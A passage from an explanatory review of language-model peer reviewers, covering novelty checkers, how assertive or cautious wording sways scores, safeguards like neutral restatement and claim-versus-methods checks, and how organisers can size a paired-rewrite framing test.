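The Idea Novelty Checker called most of the less novel papers novel, whichever model it used. One would expect this from a system that treats the lack of a close match as a sign of novelty, especially since its search left out the most recent papers. The AI Scientist-v2 check was lenient with Claude Opus 4.6 and extremely strict with GPT-5.4. So how lenient a search procedure is can depend on the model inside it, and anyone who changes the model has to test the procedure again.

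The five abstracts did not help either model catch more of the less novel papers, which is discouraging for a reviewer whose main fault is overrating novelty. GPT-5.4 had been too strict, and with the abstracts it recognised 18 more novel papers while wrongly accepting three more of the others. The prompt that used the same wording with less reasoning improved its score by just as much.

### Neutral wording and repeated verdicts

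Plainer descriptions did little to make the judges more accurate, which suggests that promotional language was not what misled them. Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reduce every abstract to a short research plan stating the work's purpose and mechanism. On single human papers, five judges' scores rose or fell by about 3 points or less, and GPT-5.2's fell by 6.3. On pairs of human papers, only Claude Sonnet 4.5's score changed significantly, and it got worse.

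Some judges were also more sensitive to the prompt when they read plans. Asking GPT-5.4 only which idea was novel lowered its accuracy on pairs of human papers by 24 points with plans and about 7 points with abstracts.

Wording may still influence verdicts despite this result. Top-rated papers may have better-written abstracts, in which case neutral wording removes a clue that is usually right. A shorter text also leaves out details that might show why an idea is new. A system could therefore become fairer to cautious authors without becoming more accurate on a set like this one.

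In their standard set-up, Sternlicht and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts for single ideas and combined six verdicts for pairs, three for each order of the two ideas. Using one verdict instead of three changed the scores on single human papers by between −4.7 and +1.4 points. When they cut the six verdicts per pair to two, one for each order, ties became more frequent. Pooling verdicts therefore helps against random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Even with six verdicts per pair, GPT-5.4's overall verdict changed on more than half of the pairs when the prompt changed.

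### Why the two evaluations disagree

Tom Hope of the Allen Institute for AI is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival camps. Much of it comes from what the models were given to read. Afzal and colleagues gave the model the submission's claims, its sentences about earlier work, and information from 20 related papers. Sternlicht and colleagues provided an edited abstract and at most five other abstracts, except in tests of systems that ran their own searches.

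Abstracts usually include enough to tell what a paper contributes. When the PhD student checked the passages extracted from the reviews, only 1 of the 47 correct ones concerned something missing from the abstract. But knowing what a paper contributes isn't enough to verify it, as the NodeCast example showed.

The tasks also differed, since a long assessment can earn partial credit for matching some of a reviewer's points, while a yes-or-no verdict is either right or wrong. The percentages aren't comparable either, because the correct answers were mostly negative in one test set and almost evenly split in the other. Always answering "not novel enough" would score well on the first set but get only about half of the second right.

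Both evaluations use reviewers' opinions as the standard, and reviewers can be wrong. Afzal and colleagues mention a protein design paper whose technique some reviewers praised as new, while reviewers who knew the field's history recognised it as old. A system that agreed with the reviewers who called it new would have been marked correct. Sternlicht and colleagues required reviewers to agree, which makes such errors less likely but also removes the difficult cases, where an editor most needs help.

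Phan and colleagues score novelty statements against retrieved papers rather than human verdicts. This avoids reviewers' errors but introduces errors from the search, which were large in their case.

Both evaluations show that instructions matter a great deal. Rewording the prompt produced both the 47-point gain in the first and the 53-point drop in GPT-5.4's accuracy in the second. The first system's success is therefore compatible with the instability in the second evaluation, and may partly be an example of it. Nobody has checked whether the better prompt works with models other than GPT-4.1 or on papers unlike those 182.

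### Does checking reduce the framing effect?

Checking can make a reviewer more accurate without making it less sensitive to wording, so these results don't show whether checking reduces the framing effect. Suppose a model gives the bold version of a paper 7 and the cautious version 6. If checking lowers both scores by one point, it may have corrected the overrating, but the gap between the two versions is still one point.

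A direct test would run reworded versions of the same papers through a system twice, once with a check against prior work and once without. A brief search of arXiv found no such experiment, but may have missed one. The two large rewriting experiments, one by Macharla Vasu and colleagues and the other by Li and colleagues, don't make this comparison. Both teams gave their reviewers a manuscript and a review form, and neither describes a literature search.

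There is some reason to expect the preference for confident wording to persist when a system checks claims against prior work. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried several review prompts in preliminary tests, and the direction and significance of all their effects stayed the same. The preference thus seems more stable than the novelty verdicts that Sternlicht and colleagues studied. A checking system also still reads the authors' words, at least when it extracts their claims.

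But checking could also reverse the effect. "The first system that decides when to search" is easier to refute than "a system that may reduce unnecessary searches", so a checker that looks for false claims might give the bold version the lower score. That would be fair if the claim is false and the reviewer is judging the authors' honesty, but not if the reviewer is judging the work, which is equally new in both versions.

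*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest indirect evidence. Its AI system revised 30 ICLR papers over five rounds, and could run new experiments as well as rewrite the text. The conference had rejected 25 of the papers. An automated reviewer that could search about a million arXiv papers assessed each version without seeing the earlier ones. The revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty.

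The remaining objections were mostly well founded. Of the 17 objections to the ideas in the final reviews, 14 cited specific earlier papers. Vats and colleagues looked up all 23 cited papers and concluded that each one existed and supported the objection that cited it.

So a reviewer that bases its objections on earlier papers may not drop them just because a manuscript has improved. But the revisions weren't designed to make the novelty claims bolder, and the revising system was told to keep the central contribution unchanged. Vats and colleagues also didn't compare the reviewer with one that couldn't search, which might have kept its objections too.

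## What other safeguards are there, and how can a reviewer be tested?

Besides searching for prior work, organisers can change an automated reviewer's instructions, the text it reads or the output they ask for. The simplest change is to tell the reviewer not to reward presentation, but in the main test on papers, this instruction lowered scores without reliably reducing the framing effect. Other safeguards look more promising, but nobody seems to have tested them on papers that differ only in framing. An organiser can run that test with about a hundred papers if the reviewer's scores are fairly stable.

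### Telling the reviewer not to reward presentation

Li and colleagues ran their rewriting experiment under two sets of review instructions. The standard set followed an ordinary conference form. The strict set also required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Under the strict instructions, the average score of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower, but the framing effect didn't shrink.

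| Change from the original paper | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive novelty claims | +0.133 | +0.242 |
| Cautious novelty claims | −0.339 | −0.366 |
| Gap between the two versions | 0.472 | 0.608 |

The effect of strict instructions varied by reviewer, so the larger gap doesn't mean that such instructions make the problem worse. Averaged over the two rewriting models, the gap widened from 0.71 to 0.87 points with GPT-5 mini, narrowed from 0.65 to 0.50 with Qwen 3.5 Flash and hardly changed with GPT-5.5.

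The strict instructions reduced leniency. Human reviewers had given the original papers an average score of 4.78. The five models' averages were 0.4 to 2.9 points higher under the standard instructions, and ranged from 0.5 points lower to 1.7 points higher under the strict ones. But the models still ranked the papers in much the same order, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 clearly improved in their agreement with the human ranking. For the other three, subtracting a constant from every score would have achieved about as much.

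The instruction may have failed because the models treat confident wording as evidence rather than presentation. In both rewriting experiments, wording affected the marks for scientific merit. A model that takes a firm claim for stronger evidence may therefore not apply the instruction to it.

Models can respond to instructions about style. With the normal instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant preference between native-style and non-native versions. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told it to give substantial weight to linguistic style, it scored the native-style versions higher 4.3 times as often as the non-native ones. But shortening the normal instructions barely affected its preference for confident wording. Neither team tried an instruction that names hedges and boosters and tells the model to disregard them, which might work better than a general warning about presentation.

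### Restating the contributions in neutral words

A more thorough approach is to have a person or another model restate the contributions plainly, then give the judge only the restatement. For the invented search system, "We introduce a fundamentally new search paradigm" and "We test a confidence trigger for search" could both become "The system searches when its confidence falls below a threshold".

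The closest test of this idea, from a different field, is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which studied how language models choose remedies for complaints about US financial companies. Models were told to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, imitating people of different ages, places, education and social status, while keeping every fact. GPT-4o-mini then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. It was slightly more generous to complaints in the style of college-educated or higher-status writers.

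For 500 complaints, GPT-4o-mini also restated all 36 versions of each in one plain, polite and chronological style before choosing a remedy. This reduced the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%. The model remained just as sensitive to changes in the facts, such as a documented bank error. So restating a text can remove much of the average effect of style without hiding the facts that matter, at least in short complaints. A repeat with 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions.

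With another model, Jev, restating reversed the age and education gaps instead of removing them. It also didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable, probably because each restatement is a new wording that can change a close decision. In 6.5% of the restated complaints, at least one of two checking models found a changed fact that could affect the remedy.

Restating a research paper is harder, because the certainty of its claims is part of the content but also sways the judge. Priest told the model to preserve the strength and certainty of every claim. Doing the same for a paper keeps the hedges, which the judge can still penalise, but dropping them leaves the judge unable to tell a tentative finding from an established one. It may be best to replace each hedge with the reason for it. For example, "The method may generalise" could become "The authors tested the method on two datasets".

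Some contributions would also look smaller than they are. A paper may be original because it poses a problem in a new way, or because it explains why a combination works when everyone expected it to fail. A plain description of the mechanism can leave this out. When Sternlicht and colleagues reduced abstracts to plain research plans, verdicts on novelty were no more accurate overall, though the researchers didn't measure how sensitive the verdicts were to wording.

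A version that takes less work is to have the reviewer describe the contribution plainly before judging it. Afzal and colleagues used this order when they put human novelty assessments into a standard format, but they didn't test it as a safeguard. The reviewer would still have the submitted paper's wording in its context when it reached its verdict.

Organisers can check whether restating a paper removes the authors' framing. They restate a bold and a cautious version of the same paper separately, then ask someone who has seen neither version to compare the restatements. If one restatement still makes a stronger claim than the other, some of the framing remains.

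### Checking claims against the paper's own methods

A search for earlier work can't catch a claim that is new but untrue of the paper itself. If the invented traffic paper claims to forecast on changing graphs, its methods section should explain what happens when a road closes. Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026), in *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, built a system for this check, which they call intra-paper verification. It uses GPT-4o in four stages:

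1. The model extracts the novelty claims from the introduction.
2. It sorts reviewers' concerns into categories, using 786 human reviews of 182 ICLR 2025 papers. The result was four categories: novelty, methodology, clarity and other issues.
3. It searches the methods section for evidence behind each claim, such as an algorithm or a training procedure, and flags claims with no support.
4. It writes a review under the four headings.

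One paper in the test claimed the "first scalable and reliable method" for generating a certain kind of training data. The system found the procedure, in which a model writes small programs that check its own answers. This confirms that the method exists, but a methods section can't show that it is the first, and its reliability has to be judged from the results. The system's review also included a judgement that similar techniques already existed in code generation, although the system doesn't search for prior work.

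Ballakuraya and colleagues tested the system on 20 of the papers, half of them accepted. Four scientists read a summary of each paper's human reviews, then rated from 1 to 5 how well a machine-written review captured the same concerns. The average rating was 3.29, where 3 means the review captured about half of the concerns. The two more experienced evaluators averaged 3.75 and the other two 2.83, so the result depends a lot on who is judging.

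Each time, the evaluators also saw a review of a different paper, without knowing which review was which. Ballakuraya and colleagues don't report the ratings for these mismatched reviews, so we can't tell how close to 3.29 a generic review would have scored. A text-similarity program rated the matching review closer to the human one for all 20 papers, but shared subject matter alone could explain that.

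The abstract attributes its strongest result, on novelty, to human evaluation, but this result came from another similarity program. The human and machine comments on novelty had an average similarity of 0.628, significantly above the threshold of 0.50, while the other three categories did not significantly exceed it. Two comments can be similar because they discuss the same method, even if they disagree about whether it is new.

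None of these measures shows whether the flagged claims lacked support. Researchers could test this by removing the procedure behind one claim from a copy of each paper, then counting how often the system flags that claim and how often it flags claims that are still supported. The check should also cover the results and appendices, where authors often put the evidence for a claim.

This safeguard could reduce the framing effect if the final judgement used only the supported claims. The bold and cautious versions of a paper describe the same methods, so a good checker should find the same support for both. But the checker also extracts claims from the introduction, where the framing is often strongest, and it may require more support for a bold claim than for a cautious one.

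### Asking for passages instead of a score

An organiser can ask the system for evidence and leave the verdict to a person. The output could be a table with a row for each contribution and columns for the authors' claim, the closest passage in earlier work, the remaining difference and the extent of the search. A human reviewer can check a passage in a few minutes, but has no similar way to check a score of 6 out of 10.

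*OpenNovelty* comes close to this. Its instructions tell the model that it is helping a human reviewer write the section on originality and is "not deciding accept/reject". When it uses quotations to refute a claim, it explains how they support its conclusion. *NoveltyScope* (2026) also checks quoted passages against stored copies of the sources, because a plausible explanation can misrepresent the work it cites. It is meant for reviewers who want to inspect and contest the evidence. It still gives a novelty score from 1 to 5, after one part of the system argues for a lower score and another for a higher one.

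Relying on one model's verdict is risky, even when the model has searched the literature. For *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched arXiv and assessed the same 415 proposed experiments. Claude rated 387 of them distinct from existing work, while GPT rated 298 distinct. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Whether an experiment counted as new therefore depended heavily on which model checked it. Human experts also disagree about novelty, so a person's verdict isn't necessarily more reliable, but a person can read the passages and take responsibility for the decision.

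Removing the score isn't enough if the system still writes an ordinary review. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had another model label the points in each review as positive or negative. Reviews of the confident versions were more positive about methodology, theory and contribution, as well as presentation, so someone who read only the text would still get a better impression of those versions. A table of quotations gives the model less opportunity to favor the confident version, although the model still chooses the passages and describes the difference. The table also takes the human reviewer more time to check, and a busy reviewer may accept the model's summary without opening the earlier paper.

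### A framing test that an organiser can run

An organiser can measure the framing effect by running a paired-rewrite test on the reviewer, instructions and search tools that the conference plans to use. The reviewer scores an assertive and a cautious version of each paper separately, and the organiser averages the differences. The papers should come from the conference's field and include weak, average and strong work. They should also have been accepted or rejected after the reviewer's training ended, so that those decisions can't be in its training data.

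If four papers score 6 and 5, 7 and 7, 4 and 5, and 6 and 5, the differences are 1, 0, −1 and 1, and the framing effect is their average, 0.25 points. Four papers are far too few to trust this result, because a reviewer can give different scores to the same text.

To study novelty claims in particular, the organiser should change only the sentences that make them. Neither of the two large rewriting experiments did this.

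People could learn from the test how to raise their scores. Li and colleagues warn that authors could use the same procedure to tailor papers to an automated reviewer. An organiser can publish the size of the effect but keep the rewritten papers and rewriting instructions private.

### How many papers the test needs

The number of papers needed depends mainly on how much the reviewer's scores vary by chance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured this by having each of their six models review the same ten papers ten times. Repeated scores for a paper had a standard deviation of 0.49 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so two Gemini reviews of the same text could easily differ by a point or more.

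If this noise is the only source of variation, the number of papers is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of repeated reviews and δ is the effect that the organiser wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The noise counts twice because each difference involves two reviews. For a standard deviation of 0.5 and an effect of 0.2 points:

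n = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 98 papers

The table applies the formula to the six models, with one review of each version.

| Reviewer | Standard deviation of repeated reviews | Papers needed to detect 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 94 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 106 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 283 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 603 |

These are minimum numbers, because some papers are probably more sensitive to framing than others. If the true effect varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.5, testing a reviewer with a noise level of 0.5 would take about 147 papers instead of 98.

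When a reviewer is noisy, reviewing each version several times saves money because fewer papers need rewriting. Four reviews per version would cut the 603 papers to about 151, with roughly the same total number of reviews. In the main part of the experiment by Li and colleagues, rewriting a manuscript cost about $5, while a review cost less than 20 cents. Repeated reviews don't reduce the variation between papers, though, so there is a limit to how few papers an organiser can use.

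Testing whether a safeguard helps requires more papers, because the organiser has to measure the framing effect with and without it and then compare two uncertain figures. With a noise level of 0.5, detecting a 0.2-point reduction in the effect takes about 196 papers.

To test whether a reviewer ignores framing, the organiser should decide in advance how large an effect is acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. A statistically insignificant effect doesn't prove that the reviewer ignores framing. With 98 papers and a noise level of 0.5, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 points either side of the average effect. An average of 0.03 would meet a limit of 0.2 points, but an average of 0.10 would not, even though neither is significantly different from zero.

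### Controls for changed content and for rewriting

The test is fair only if both versions describe the same science. Someone who doesn't know the scores should compare each version with the original and list any change to a result, limitation or claim. Language models can help, but their judgements vary. When Priest had two models check rewritten complaints for changes that could affect the remedy, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, with little overlap. Both caught nearly all the deliberate changes, so they disagreed about subtler ones. A person should settle these, and the organiser should repeat the analysis without any paper whose content changed.

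Rewriting can also change scores by itself. To measure this, the organiser can add a paraphrase that keeps the original level of certainty. Suppose the original scores 5.3, the paraphrase 4.8, the assertive version 4.9 and the cautious version 4.5. Rewriting alone lowered the score by 0.5. Compared with the paraphrase, assertive wording raised the score by 0.1 and cautious wording lowered it by 0.3. Without the paraphrase, assertive wording would seem to have lowered the score by 0.4.

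Using at least two rewriting models helps, because each rewrites in its own way. In one of Priest's analyses, the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint, while the imitated writer's age, place, education and status accounted for about 1.6%.

A reviewer that gives every paper a 5 would pass the framing test, so the organiser also needs papers that differ in substance, such as copies with a key experiment removed, to check that the scores change. Priest changed important facts in complaints while keeping the style the same, and the models responded at least 49 times more strongly to those changes than to the largest difference in style.

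It also helps to confirm that the test can detect a biased reviewer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this by instructing six models to give weight to linguistic style. Their test found a significant preference for native-style papers in four of them, but not in Qwen3 VL or GLM 4.7. Those two may have ignored the instruction, or the test may have missed the bias because it used only 126 papers.

### Testing whether the verdict is right

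A reviewer whose judgments don't change with framing can still be wrong about novelty, so its accuracy needs a separate test. One option is to score how well earlier papers support its novelty statements, as Phan and colleagues do. A statement gets 2 points if the evidence supports it, 1 if it is overstated, 0 if the evidence is ambiguous, −1 if it is understated and −2 if it is unsupported. They then add 2 to the average and divide by 4 to get a score from 0 to 1.

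This scale has a drawback for anyone worried about overrating. A reviewer whose statements all went too far would score 0.75, while one whose statements were all too weak would score 0.25. Organisers should therefore report how many statements fall into each category. The test should also include some papers whose ideas are known to have appeared in an earlier paper.
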